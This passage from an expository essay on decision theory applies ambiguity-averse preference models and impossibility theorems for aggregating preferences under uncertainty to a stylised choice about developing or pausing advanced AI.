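A convenient choice is φ(*x*) = −exp(−*ax*), where a larger *a* means a stronger dislike of ambiguity. With equal weights and *a* = 10, φ is about −0.000055 on the low estimate and −0.000335 on the high one, and the average is about −0.000195. A sure utility of about 0.854 has the same φ, so developing is worth that much to Carol, and she develops. With *a* = 20, developing is worth 0.833 and she pauses. Her choice changes when *a* is about 11.5. The value of developing approaches the expected utility of 0.89 as *a* falls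 towards zero, and the maxmin figure of 0.80 as *a* grows without limit.

Because these utilities are probabilities, we can judge whether a particular *a* is reasonable. If *a* = 10, Carol finds an ambiguous chance of abundance that averages 89% just as good as a known chance of 85.4%, so she would give up 3.6 percentage points to be rid of the ambiguity. If *a* = 20, she would give up 5.7 points.

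The model's main assumption is that people can also bet on which distribution is correct, and that they maximise expected utility when they do. Their φ is concave if they are more averse to risk in those bets than in lotteries with known odds. The assumption makes sense for an urn, because someone can tip out the balls and count them. But if the world develops AI and survives, nobody will be able to check whether the risk was 2% or 20%, so we can't observe Carol's μ and φ by paying her on such bets.

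The exponential φ also lets pessimistic estimates have a large influence even when they carry very little weight. Suppose Carol finds a third report that puts *p* at 50%. She gives it a weight of only 1% and divides the rest equally between the original two. The expected utility of developing falls only from 0.89 to 0.886, but the smooth value with *a* = 10 falls from 0.854 to 0.825, so she now pauses. If Carol used maxmin instead, merely including the report in her prior set would make her value developing at 0.50.

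### Guarding against the wrong weights

Instead of disliking variation, Carol might worry that her equal weights are wrong. *Variational preferences*, a model that Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini introduced in 2006, can describe this worry. She looks for the distribution that is worst for the act, as in maxmin, but adds a penalty *c*(*P*) to each distribution's expected utility:

*V*(*f*) = min over all *P* of { E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)] + *c*(*P*) }.

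The penalty is larger for distributions she finds less plausible. Since she takes the lowest total, a large penalty keeps an implausible distribution from determining her choice. Maxmin is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the prior set and infinite outside it.

To calculate a value, we have to choose a penalty. Hansen (2026), in *Robust Policy Assessment and Intertemporal Valuation*, often uses relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If *w* is the weight on the 20% estimate, the penalty for departing from equal weights is

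ξ [*w* ln(2*w*) + (1 − *w*) ln(2(1 − *w*))],

where ξ is larger if Carol trusts her equal weights more. For ξ = 0.1, some of the totals are as follows.

| Weight on the 20% estimate | Expected utility of developing | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.890 | 0 | 0.890 |
| 70% | 0.854 | 0.008 | 0.862 |
| 86% | 0.825 | 0.029 | 0.854 |
| 100% | 0.800 | 0.069 | 0.869 |

The lowest possible total is 0.854, so Carol develops. If she trusts her weights only half as much (ξ = 0.05), the lowest total is 0.833, reached with 97% of the weight on the high estimate, so she pauses.

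These are the same values that the smooth model gave for *a* = 10 and *a* = 20. Hansen notes that an entropy penalty produces the same ranking as smooth preferences, but for a different reason. Carol puts 86% of the weight on the high estimate to see how much worse off she could be if her weights are wrong, not because she believes it deserves that much. Hansen recommends examining these worst-case distributions when deciding how ambiguity-averse to be, and Carol might well think 86% a sensible precaution and 97% an excessive one. He also distinguishes doubt about the weights from the suspicion that every model is wrong. If Carol suspects that neither 2% nor 20% is close to the truth, she needs a further adjustment.

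Variational preferences weaken the independence axiom further. If Carol mixes two acts with a constant act, her ranking must stay the same when she replaces that constant with another, but it may change when the proportions of the mixture change. Suppose there is a known 90% chance that a catastrophe will happen whatever the government does. If ξ = 0.05, developing is worth about 0.088 and pausing 0.085, so Carol develops. Without the 90% risk, she would pause. The risk doesn't change the estimates of *p*, but it makes the difference they make to her overall prospects a tenth as large, and when differences are small she behaves almost like an expected-utility maximiser. If she had maxmin preferences, she would pause in both cases.

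### Leaving the choice open

All these models give Carol an answer, once she has chosen α, *a* or a penalty. Truman Bewley proposed in 1986 that she might not have one. In his model, a person prefers *f* to *g* only if *f* has the higher expected utility under every distribution in her prior set:

*f* is better than *g* if and only if E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)] > E*ₚ*[*u*(*g*)] for every *P* in *C*.

Pausing scores 0.85 on both estimates, while developing scores 0.98 on the low estimate and 0.80 on the high one, so Carol doesn't rank the two acts. Bewley's model satisfies full independence but drops completeness, the axiom that a person can compare any two acts.

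Being unable to rank two acts is different from being indifferent between them. If Carol were indifferent, any small improvement to pausing, such as raising its value from 0.85 to 0.86, would make her choose it. If she has Bewley preferences, she still can't rank the two acts after that improvement.

She can rank other acts. Developing with a reliable off switch, as in the earlier example, is worth 0.997 on the low estimate and 0.97 on the high one, so it is better than both pausing and developing without one, whichever estimate is right. All the models also rank it above both.

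To predict what people do with unranked acts, Bewley also assumed inertia, meaning that people keep their current plan unless an alternative is better under every distribution. The decision then depends on what counts as the current plan. Carol lets the government continue developing AI if it is already doing so, but she also leaves a moratorium in place if one is in force.

Carol's answers depend on her valuing the status quo at 0.85. The next table shows where other people with the same two estimates would switch from developing to pausing.

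| Model | Develops if the status quo is worth less than | Pauses if it is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, equal weights | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Smooth, *a* = 10 | 0.854 | 0.854 |
| Smooth, *a* = 20 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Maxmin | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Bewley | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Ann, who values the status quo at 0.6, would develop the technology under every model. Someone who thinks extinction is vastly worse than missing out on abundance might value the status quo at 0.99 and would pause development under every model. With these estimates, moving from equal-weight expected utility to maxmin changes the decision only for people who value the status quo between 0.80 and 0.89.

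Ambiguity aversion favours pausing in this example because the value of pausing is known. In reality a pause might be ambiguous too, for example if another country might then develop AI less carefully and cause a catastrophe. Suppose Carol thinks the chance of catastrophe after a pause is anywhere from 0% to 10%. The lowest expected utility of pausing is then 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, which is below the 0.80 for developing, so Carol develops if she follows the maxmin rule.

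### How common is ambiguity aversion?

Most experiments that repeat Ellsberg's urn experiment find widespread ambiguity aversion, but most of the participants have been Western university students. In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti (2020) tested 80 policymakers from 49 countries through interviews at the UN climate conference in Paris. Most were senior officials with substantial influence over what their governments agreed to.

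The policymakers considered urns of red and black balls. They knew how many of each color were in one urn. A coin toss determined the numbers in another. For a third, two "experts" each gave their own assessment of the contents. Carol's position is much like the case of the third urn, since she has two estimates of *p* and no agreed way to combine them.

Berger and Bosetti found that policymakers are generally ambiguity averse. One possible explanation is that people merely struggle with two-stage gambles, such as a coin toss followed by a draw. The urn with the coin toss tests this, because anyone who can do the arithmetic can work out its odds. In some earlier experiments, people who mishandled such gambles also tended to dislike ambiguity. But the policymakers who disliked ambiguity weren't necessarily unable to do the arithmetic. Policymakers' country of origin and skill with numbers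 affected how they treated the coin-toss urn but not how they treated ambiguity. A laboratory experiment with 189 students supported the main results.

This is some of the best evidence about decision makers, though the sample is small and the task was unlike their work. Berger and Bosetti kept the urns free of policy context to make the task easy to understand. They acknowledge that people may behave differently on subjects where they feel competent, and that there is relatively little evidence that choices between urns predict behaviour elsewhere. In their review of the experiments, *Ambiguity Attitudes* (2015), Trautmann and van de Kuilen also describe the results on behaviour outside the laboratory as mixed.

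Attitudes to ambiguity also depend on whether people stand to gain or lose, and on how likely the outcome is. Ellsberg's bets concern gains with a moderate chance of winning. *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, by Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, reports tests of more than 500 people with gains, losses and mixtures of the two, at different likelihoods. Participants showed the usual aversion for moderately likely gains. With losses or lower likelihoods, they were generally neutral towards ambiguity or even preferred it.

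Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, used the movements of stock indices, a natural source of uncertainty, instead of urns. Their participants disliked ambiguity about likely gains and unlikely losses but liked it for unlikely gains and likely losses. On unlikely losses, which matter most for AI catastrophe, this seems to conflict only partly with the results of Kocher and his colleagues, because most of Kocher's participants were neutral and the rest tended to dislike ambiguity about unlikely losses.

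None of the models explains this whole pattern if everyone is ambiguity averse. A maxmin person, for example, dislikes ambiguity about gains and losses of every likelihood. The variant with weights on the worst and best cases allows people to like ambiguity, but α would have to change with the type of bet to match the data.

### From unlikely losses to extinction

Experimenters have rarely studied very small probabilities, partly because people have little reason to think hard about a tiny chance of losing a small sum. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018), in *Zooming in on Ambiguity Attitudes*, used higher stakes. They presented 99 students at a Dutch university with a bag of tickets that had numbers between 1 and 200. The students didn't know how many tickets were in the bag or which numbers were on them. Each student picked six numbers. In one version, a student could win €300 if the ticket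 drawn had one of certain numbers. In the other, students received €300 at the start and could lose it in the same way.

For each event, such as drawing one of two chosen numbers, Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu found each student's matching probability, the known probability that she considered equally good or equally bad. If she is neutral towards ambiguity, her matching probabilities add up. For example, if she matches each of two numbers with 0.5%, she should match the pair with 1%. The test works whatever she believes about the bag.

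The matching probabilities for unlikely events didn't add up in this way. Students gave these events more total weight when they judged them separately than when they judged them together as one larger event, and the effect was stronger for losses. About a third of the students were close to neutral, and the rest gave unlikely events too much weight to varying degrees. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu point out that someone could exploit such people, for instance by splitting one insurance contract into several and charging more in total.

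Maxmin can explain why people give too much weight to an unlikely loss, but not why they would do the same for an unlikely gain. A pessimist uses the highest plausible probability for each loss, so her probabilities for two separate losses can add up to more than her probability for the pair. For gains she uses the lowest plausible probability, so the separate probabilities can never add up to more than the one for the pair. Maxmin may therefore describe a person's fear of a small chance of catastrophe but misdescribe how she treats a small chance of a breakthrough.

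It isn't obvious which of these findings applies to AI, because people can describe the same act in different ways. Developing gives Carol a likely gain, an 80% to 98% chance of abundance, and an unlikely loss, a 2% to 20% chance of catastrophe. If she follows Baillon and Bleichrodt's pattern, she will dislike the ambiguity under either description. But if she compares both outcomes with the status quo, developing is a mixture of gain and loss, and most people in Kocher's experiments were neutral about ambiguity in such mixtures. Someone who thinks catastrophe is more likely than not faces a likely loss, and the stock-index experiments showed a preference for ambiguity about likely losses.

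The experiments cover the relevant probabilities, but not losses like those from an AI catastrophe. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu's participants could choose matching probabilities of up to 5.5% for the unlikely events, and other researchers have studied likelihoods of 10% to 30%. Participants in the Dutch experiment could lose no more than the €300 they had just received, and they decided only for themselves. A decision about AI affects people who have no say in it, including future generations, and nobody could recover from a bad result. Attitudes can also change as people gain experience of unlikely events, but people can't gain that kind of experience with extinction.

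None of these experiments shows whether such differences make people more averse to ambiguity, less averse, or unsure what they prefer. Researchers can't expose people to a real risk of extinction, but they could ask them to choose between a technology with a known 11% risk of catastrophe and one for which two equally credible experts give 2% and 20%. The answers would be hypothetical, but so were the choices on which Ellsberg based his argument.

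## Why can ambiguity-averse preferences not be combined as Harsanyi combined expected utilities?

Maxmin, smooth and variational preferences can each be represented by one number for each act. Adding up people's weighted numbers, as Harsanyi did with expected utilities, respects unanimous preferences but can violate statewise dominance, because society may choose an act whose outcome it considers worse in every state. No formula can respect both unanimity and statewise dominance while giving weight to two ambiguity-averse people with different tastes, if society ranks all acts and uses expected utility for known odds.

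### A policy for Ada and Ben

Ada and Ben both rank catastrophe below the status quo and the status quo below abundance. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, Ada values the status quo at 0.8 and Ben values it at 0.2. Society weights them equally, so it values the status quo at 0.5. (These numbers, and the others in this section, are illustrations.)

Ada and Ben's government is considering a policy, *g*. If event *E* happens, the government pauses AI development. Otherwise it takes a gamble with a known 50% chance of abundance and 50% chance of catastrophe. Ada and Ben have read the same evidence about *E* and have the same prior set, in which the probability of *E* ranges from 0.2 to 0.8.

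| | Pause (if *E*) | Gamble (if not *E*) | Maxmin value of *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| Society | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Ada prefers the pause to the gamble, so her worst case is that *E* is unlikely, and *g* is worth 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.56 to her. Ben prefers the gamble, so his worst case is that *E* is likely, and *g* is worth 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.26 to him.

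Now suppose Ada and Ben are instead offered a lottery with known odds: a 45% chance of the status quo, 32.5% of catastrophe and 22.5% of abundance. It is worth 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.225 = 0.585 to Ada and 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.225 = 0.315 to Ben. Both prefer it to *g*, so by the Pareto principle society must prefer it too. But society values the lottery at only 0.45, whereas *g* gives society 0.5 whether or not *E* happens. Statewise dominance therefore requires society to rank *g* at least as high as the lottery, which contradicts the ranking required by the Pareto principle.

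Society can't solve this by becoming more ambiguity averse or by using a different set of priors. The policy is worth 0.5 to society in both states, so the probability of *E* doesn't affect its value.

To see where the lottery's percentages come from, suppose the government tossed a fair coin to choose between the pause and the gamble. This would give a 50% chance of the status quo and a 25% chance each of catastrophe and abundance, worth 0.65 to Ada and 0.35 to Ben. Each would gain 0.09 compared with *g*, because the coin has known odds and *E* does not. The lottery is this coin toss with a 10% chance that catastrophe happens instead. That extra risk lowers the value by 0.065 for Ada and 0.035 for Ben, which is less than the 0.09 each gains, so both accept it to avoid the ambiguity. Society faced no ambiguity to begin with, so the lottery only adds risk for society.

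### Why a shared prior set is not enough

Ada and Ben can both gain from the coin toss because it works like mutual insurance. Compared with *g*, it gives Ada 0.15 less utility if *E* happens and 0.15 more if it doesn't, and the reverse for Ben. The average of their utilities stays at 0.5 in each state.

If both maximised expected utility with the same probability *p* for *E*, they couldn't both want this exchange. Ada's expected gain would be 0.15(1 − *p*) − 0.15*p*, and Ben's would be the negative of that. But when they use maxmin, Ada judges *g* as if *p* were 0.2, and Ben judges it as if *p* were 0.8. At those probabilities, each gains 0.09.

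So two people can share a set of priors and still judge the same policy by different priors in it, because they fear different things. This is why Harsanyi's result for people with a common probability doesn't extend to people with a common set of probabilities. Ada and Ben choose much like expected-utility maximisers who disagree about the odds, although they disagree only about how good the status quo is.

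### The theorem of Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud

Gajdos and colleagues prove that the conflict arises for both maxmin preferences and the variant that also gives weight to the best case, as well as for several other models. Their theorem holds even when a person's tastes depend on the state of the world.

The theorem concerns an event *E* and a set of acts that they call regular. For maxmin preferences, the regular acts can simply be those that give the same lottery with known odds in every state. In general, a set of acts is regular for someone if it has three properties:

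- Any mixture of two regular acts is also regular.
- Regular acts provide no hedge. If she compares two acts that each give one regular act if *E* happens and another if it doesn't, then mixing both with the same regular act, in the same proportions, leaves her ranking unchanged.
- If she prefers "*x* if *E*, *z* otherwise" to "*y* if *E*, *z* otherwise", she doesn't reverse that preference when another regular act replaces *z* in both. This is a weak form of Savage's sure-thing principle, and people can satisfy it while making Ellsberg's choices.

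The theorem assumes that every individual and society rank all acts completely, consistently and without sudden jumps, and that each has a regular set. It also assumes that the diversity condition holds among the acts that are regular for everybody, including society. Then society satisfies the Pareto principle if and only if two things are true. One is that society's value for any act built from two of these common regular acts, one for *E* and one for not *E*, is a weighted sum of the individual values,

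*V*₀ = λ₁*V*₁ + … + λₙ*V*ₙ + μ,

where no weight λ is negative and at least one is positive. The other is that if two or more people have positive weights, all of them are neutral towards uncertainty about *E*.

Society's ranking either follows a weighted sum of uncertainty-neutral people's utilities or is a dictatorship, which here means that it always matches one person's preferences, whether or not she holds any power. If Ada is ambiguity averse, society can copy her and ignore Ben, or ignore Ada, but it can't give both of them weight. This is true even if everyone has the same prior set, and even if Ben is neutral or likes ambiguity. Harsanyi assumed that people use expected utility, but Gajdos and colleagues derive neutrality from much weaker assumptions.

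They find the conclusion troubling, because a ruling party or a president might treat it as permission to act dictatorially. The theorem would not justify this, since it gives no more reason to accept a dictator than to reject one of the assumptions. It does undermine the common practice in economics of modeling a whole population as one representative person. As Gajdos and colleagues point out, a representative maxmin person makes little sense even if everyone is a maxmin person with the same prior set.

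### How the proof works

The proof first shows that the Pareto principle requires society's value for an option to be a weighted sum of the individuals' values. For lotteries with known odds, this is Harsanyi's theorem. To extend it to *g*, we can use a lottery with a 50% chance of the status quo, 16% of abundance and 34% of catastrophe. It is worth 0.56 to Ada and 0.26 to Ben, so each considers it exactly as good as *g*. Society must then be indifferent between the two. If society preferred *g*, for example, we could improve the lottery so slightly that society still preferred *g* while Ada and Ben both preferred the lottery, which would violate the Pareto principle. The lottery is worth 0.41 to society, so *g* is also worth 0.41, the average of Ada's and Ben's values. Gajdos and colleagues obtain the general formula from an earlier theorem by De Meyer and Mongin.

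The rest of the proof shows that two people with positive weights must be neutral. For this, Gajdos and colleagues measure a person's attitude to uncertainty about *E* by a number *k*. For any two regular acts *x* and *y*,

*V*(*x* if *E*, *y* if not) + *V*(*y* if *E*, *x* if not) − *V*(*x*) − *V*(*y*) = *k* |*V*(*x*) − *V*(*y*)|.

If *x* is abundance and *y* is catastrophe, the first two terms are the values of a bet on *E* and a bet against it. Ada values each bet at 0.2, so her *k* is 0.2 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.6. For a maxmin person, *k* is minus the width of their probability range for *E*. The same quantity appeared in the earlier test with two bets, where the answers added up to 65% instead of 100%. A neutral person has *k* = 0, and someone who likes the uncertainty has a positive *k*. *On the impossibility of preference aggregation under uncertainty* (Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud, 2005), an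 earlier version of the paper, describes a *k* other than zero as a kink in the preferences. In Ada's case, the probability she uses for *E* jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 when the outcome under *E* changes from the better one to the worse one.

Everyone with a positive weight must have the same *k* as society. If Ada strictly prefers one of two outcomes and Ben is indifferent between them, only Ada's valuations affect how society ranks acts built from those outcomes, so society's *k* must equal hers. By the same argument, using two outcomes that matter only to Ben, it must also equal his. Society therefore can't combine an ambiguity-averse person's preferences with an ambiguity-neutral person's, or let one person's dislike of ambiguity cancel another's liking for it.

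Now take two outcomes that society finds equally good but that Ada and Ben rank in opposite ways. The status quo and the 50-50 gamble are such a pair. The right-hand side of the equation is zero for society, because both are worth 0.5. On the left-hand side, we need the values of *g* and of its mirror image, which takes the gamble if *E* happens and pauses otherwise. The weighted sum values each at 0.41, so the left-hand side is 0.41 + 0.41 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.18. We can also write this as

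−0.6 × (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3),

where −0.6 is the common *k*, the two 0.5s are the weights, and each 0.3 is the difference between the pair for one person. The part in brackets is positive whenever Ada and Ben both have weight. The total can therefore be zero only if *k* is zero, which means that both are neutral.

In the 2005 version, Gajdos and colleagues trace the failure to a clash between two kinds of monotonicity. The Pareto principle requires society's value to rise when every person's value rises. The weak sure-thing principle requires that if society prefers one act to another both when *E* happens and when it doesn't, it prefers that act overall. Expected utility with a common probability satisfies both principles. If we drop the weak sure-thing principle for society, the weighted sum is acceptable again, but society then has to choose the lottery rather than *g*.

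### The same conflict in the smooth model

Maxmin is an extreme rule, and its jumps might cause the trouble. The smooth model has no jumps, so we can use it to check. Suppose Ada and Ben think the probability of *E* is either 0.2 or 0.8, give the two equal weight, and use the exponential φ from the previous section with *a* = 10.

| | Expected utility of *g* if *p* = 0.2 | Expected utility of *g* if *p* = 0.8 | Smooth value of *g* | Value of the new lottery |
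|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.614 | 0.6175 |
| Ben | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.314 | 0.3325 |
| Society | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.475 |

The new lottery is the fair coin toss with a 5% chance that catastrophe happens instead, so it gives a 47.5% chance of the status quo, 28.75% of catastrophe and 23.75% of abundance. Ada and Ben both prefer it to *g*, but *g* is better for society in both states.

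The conflict is smaller than under maxmin. Each of them would give up about 3.6 percentage points of known chance to avoid the ambiguity, compared with 9 under maxmin. Ada prefers the lottery by less than half a point. If *a* were 1, each would give up only about 0.4 points, and we would need a lottery with a much smaller extra risk to produce the conflict. The conflict disappears only when φ is a straight line. The example also works for variational preferences with an entropy penalty, because these preferences give the same values.

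Gajdos and colleagues give a similar counterexample using a simpler version of the model. Two people agree that *E* has a 50% chance, and each applies a concave function to the outcome in each state. An act gives one person a utility of 1/4 and the other zero if *E* happens, and the reverse if it doesn't. Both people would rather have 1/8 for certain, but a society that weights them equally finds the two options equally good. Gajdos and colleagues call the example "not pathological". They don't need to specify the concave functions, so it works even if both people have the same attitude to ambiguity. Their theorem doesn't cover smooth preferences, because mixing two acts with a known lottery can change how a person with those preferences ranks them. They only conjecture a more general impossibility.

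### From particular models to all monotone preferences

Zuber proves a result that covers the smooth model. He assumes that society and every individual rank all acts completely and consistently, use expected utility for lotteries with known odds, and respect strict statewise dominance, which means that improving an act's outcome in any state makes the act better if its outcome gets no worse in any other state. Maxmin, variational and smooth preferences can all satisfy these conditions. Ada and Ben's maxmin preferences do, since neither state can have a probability below 0.2. Someone who thought *E* might be impossible would violate strict dominance, because she might not care what happens if *E* occurs. Zuber says he excludes such cases for simplicity, and the theorem of Gajdos and colleagues can still apply to them.

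He then adds the diversity condition and strict Pareto, and concludes that society can satisfy all the conditions only if every individual maximises expected utility and everyone uses the same probabilities. Society's value is then Harsanyi's weighted sum. Even a dictatorship violates strict Pareto. If Ada dictated and were indifferent between two acts while Ben preferred one, society would be indifferent too.

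Ada and Ben's case contains the main idea of the proof. Write *A*₁ and *A*₂ for Ada's utilities in the two states, *B*₁ and *B*₂ for Ben's, and *w* for Ada's weight. By the Pareto principle, society's value can depend only on how Ada and Ben each value the whole act. By statewise dominance, it can depend only on society's utility in each state. Both are possible only if, for all the utilities that can occur,

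*W*(*I*ᴬ(*A*₁, *A*₂), *I*ᴮ(*B*₁, *B*₂)) = *I*⁰(*wA*₁ + (1 − *w*)*B*₁, *wA*₂ + (1 − *w*)*B*₂).

The functions *I*ᴬ, *I*ᴮ and *I*⁰ describe how Ada, Ben and society evaluate uncertainty, and *W* combines the two people's valuations. Zuber requires only that all four be continuous and increasing. Mathematicians had already solved equations of this form, and in every solution the functions are sums, possibly after a change of scale. Harsanyi's theorem for known odds fixes the scale, since it makes society's utility within each state a plain weighted sum. So *I*ᴬ, *I*ᴮ and *I*⁰ must each multiply the utility in each state by a fixed number and add the results. These numbers are the same for everyone and can be scaled to add up to one, so they are a common probability distribution.

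Ambiguity aversion doesn't fit into such a sum, because the sum's weights are fixed. Ada gives *E* a weight of 0.2 when it leads to her better outcome and 0.8 when it leads to her worse one, so how much an improvement under *E* matters to her depends on what she gets if *E* doesn't happen.

Mongin and Pivato (2015), in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, independently reached the same conclusion without using lotteries or assuming expected utility even for known odds. They represent an act as a table of utilities with a row for each person and a column for each state. If only one person's row changes, society must follow that person's preference. If only one column changes, society must follow its own preference about what happens in that state, and this preference must be the same in every state. Society's ranking must also be continuous and rise whenever a single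 number in the table rises. From these assumptions, with some conditions on which tables are possible, they derive expected utility for every individual and for society, all with the same probabilities.

Mongin and Pivato recognise that people can read this result in two ways. It strengthens Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum, because the argument now needs much weaker premises about how people treat uncertainty, but it also means the argument fails outside expected-utility theory. Someone who considers Ellsberg's choices reasonable will probably take it as an impossibility result, while a follower of Savage can take it as one more reason for everyone to maximise expected utility. But a government that has to combine its citizens' actual preferences can't use the theorem to make them ambiguity-neutral.

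Bewley preferences fall outside all three theorems because they leave some acts unranked. If Ada had them, she couldn't rank *g* against the first lottery, since *g* is worth anything from 0.56 to 0.74 to her and the lottery is worth 0.585. Ben couldn't rank the two either, so society would have no unanimous preference to respect.

### Other weights and narrower ranges

Equal weights are not responsible for Ada and Ben's problem. If Ada's weight is *w*, society values the status quo at

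σ = 0.8*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*),

which lies strictly between 0.2 and 0.8 as long as both have some weight. Change the policy so that the gamble it takes without *E* has a known chance σ of abundance. Society then gets σ in both states. Now replace *E* with a fair coin. For maxmin preferences with the same range as before, Ada gains 0.3(0.8 − σ) and Ben gains 0.3(σ − 0.2). Both gains are positive, so we can add a small risk of catastrophe that leaves both of them better off than under the policy but leaves society worse off.

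Suppose Ada has nine tenths of the weight, so σ is 0.74. The new policy is worth 0.752 to Ada and 0.308 to Ben. A coin toss with a 2% chance of catastrophe added is worth about 0.755 to Ada and 0.461 to Ben, so both prefer it. Society prefers the policy, because it values the coin toss at about 0.725, less than the 0.74 that the policy gives in each state. The conflict disappears if Ada has all the weight, because society then values the status quo at 0.8, as she does, and she has nothing to gain from the coin. This is the dictatorship that the theorem of Gajdos and colleagues allows.

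Narrowing the set of priors doesn't remove the conflict either. If the probability of *E* lies between *p*₁ and *p*₂, we can use a biased coin that leads to the pause with a known probability *r* strictly between the two. Ada gains (*r* − *p*₁)(0.8 − σ) and Ben gains (*p*₂ − *r*)(σ − 0.2). Both gains are positive, though tiny, even if the range is only 10% to 11%. If the range shrinks to a single probability, no such *r* exists and Harsanyi's result applies again.

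The argument also works in the smooth model, for any positive weights. If the two distributions have equal weight, the policy and the fair coin toss have the same average expected utility for each person. Only the policy's expected utility varies between the distributions, so anyone with a concave φ prefers the coin toss.

### Are these acts too contrived to matter?

No government will ever choose between *g* and a lottery with a 32.5% chance of catastrophe, and the conflict doesn't arise in the simplest real decision, whether to develop AI or pause. Suppose Ada, Ben and society all use maxmin with the same range for the probability that control fails. The worst case for each of them is the highest probability in that range, so they all use it to evaluate developing. Since they also agree about the values of catastrophe and abundance, developing has the same value for all of them. Society's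 value for the status quo is the average of Ada's and Ben's, so society pauses if both of them prefer to pause and develops if both prefer to develop.

The conflict arises only if some act turns out better for Ada in one state and better for Ben in another. Conditional policies often have this feature. A government might pause only if other countries sign a treaty, or only if a safety test fails, and people who disagree about the value of a pause will then hope for different events.

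If we keep the first lottery and give the gamble in *g* anything from a 46% to a 53% chance of abundance, Ada and Ben still prefer the lottery under maxmin, and society still does better with *g* in both states.

Known odds are harder to defend, because nobody can offer a gamble on abundance with a reliable 50% chance. But we can rebuild the example without lotteries. Suppose there are three possible outcomes that involve no further uncertainty:

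| Outcome | Ada | Ben | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long moratorium | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Supervised release of advanced AI | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Short moratorium, then a slow release | 0.585 | 0.315 | 0.45 |

A conditional policy imposes the long moratorium if a treaty comes into force and otherwise allows the supervised release. If the probability of the treaty ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, the policy is worth 0.56 to Ada and 0.26 to Ben under maxmin. Both would rather have the short moratorium with certainty, although society considers it worse than either result of the policy.

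Mongin and Pivato's theorem also answers part of the objection, because it doesn't assume that society can choose every imaginable act and allows for constraints on which combinations of utilities are possible across people and states. However, it requires that each person could be made slightly better or worse off in each state without changing anything else, and that the same social outcomes are possible in every state. The second requirement is plausible for a treaty, but less so for developing AI, which can't bring abundance in the state where AI escapes control. Someone who considers only acts that could really happen may therefore reject a premise of the theorem for some decisions about AI, but this doesn't help with the treaty policy.

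A society could still reasonably treat its rule as a rule of thumb, following it in ordinary cases and not worrying about rare conflicts. But it would still need to decide what to do when a conflict arises, and this approach doesn't produce a version of Harsanyi's theorem, which was supposed to determine how society ranks everything it might choose.

### Why agreement on the order of outcomes does not help

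Gajdos and colleagues illustrate their theorem with two people who consider every probability possible. One likes only outcome *x*, the other likes only outcome *y*, and an act gives *x* in one state and *y* in the other. The act is worth zero to each person in their own worst case, so the weighted sum is zero, even though society attaches positive value to both outcomes.

Such a complete conflict of tastes seems unlikely when the outcomes include human extinction. Ada and Ben, for example, agree that catastrophe is worst and abundance is best, so they rank the outcomes the same way. But they value the status quo differently, so they meet the diversity condition as Ann and Bob did.

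Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, notes that the condition is equivalent to the individuals' utility functions being linearly independent, a result he credits to Weymark. For Ada and Ben, this means neither person's utilities are just the other's on a different scale. If both are scaled to give catastrophe 0 and abundance 1, any difference in how they value the status quo satisfies the condition.

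A third citizen, Dana, joins Ada and Ben. She shares their prior set and values the status quo at 0.5. Her utilities are the average of theirs, so the diversity condition fails for the group. She values *g* at 0.5 and the first lottery at 0.45, so the preference for the lottery is no longer unanimous. An equally weighted society that uses maxmin with the same prior set ranks everything as Dana does, so it never goes against a preference that all three share.

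This is less reassuring than it seems. Ada and Ben both prefer the fair coin toss to *g*, and Dana is indifferent between them. Strict Pareto then requires society to prefer the coin toss, while statewise dominance requires society to be indifferent, because both options give it 0.5 in each state. Zuber remarks that his impossibility result still holds if only some individuals meet the diversity condition, though the weights are then no longer unique. Real outcomes also differ in more respects than these three do, so there may be no citizen whose tastes match society's in every respect.

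The impossibility disappears if everyone has the same utilities. Gajdos and colleagues show that a weighted sum is then possible even if people have different attitudes to betting on *E*. Zuber considers the assumption of identical utilities restrictive. It also removes much of the original problem, since Harsanyi wanted to combine the preferences of people who want different things.

People with similar but not identical tastes still face the conflict, in proportion to their disagreement. With equal weights and a range from 0.2 to 0.8, replacing *E* with a fair coin gives each of two maxmin people a gain of 0.15 times the difference between their values for the status quo. For Ada and Ben, the difference is 0.6, so each gains 0.09. Ann and Bob value the status quo at 0.6 and 0.8, a difference of 0.2, so each gains 0.03. If the difference were 0.02, each would gain only 0.003, and a society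 might reasonably decide to ignore it.

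## What happens when people also disagree about the probabilities?

Ada and Ben want different things but share a prior set. Many people who disagree about AI don't share one, and differing beliefs create a conflict that doesn't depend on ambiguity aversion. Even if every citizen and society itself follow Savage, each with one exact probability for each event, society can't respect every unanimous preference while giving weight to people with different tastes, unless those people also have the same probabilities.

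### Agreement for opposite reasons

A government proposes a public AI laboratory. The laboratory might draw researchers into safety work and slow the development of advanced AI, or it might give companies cheap computing power and speed development up. The cautious half of the country wants development to slow and is 80% confident that it would. The enthusiastic half wants it to speed up and is 80% confident of that. (These numbers are illustrations, as are all the others in this section that don't come from a named source.)

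| | Laboratory slows development | Laboratory speeds it up | No laboratory | Expected value of the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious half | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Enthusiastic half | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Society, with equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

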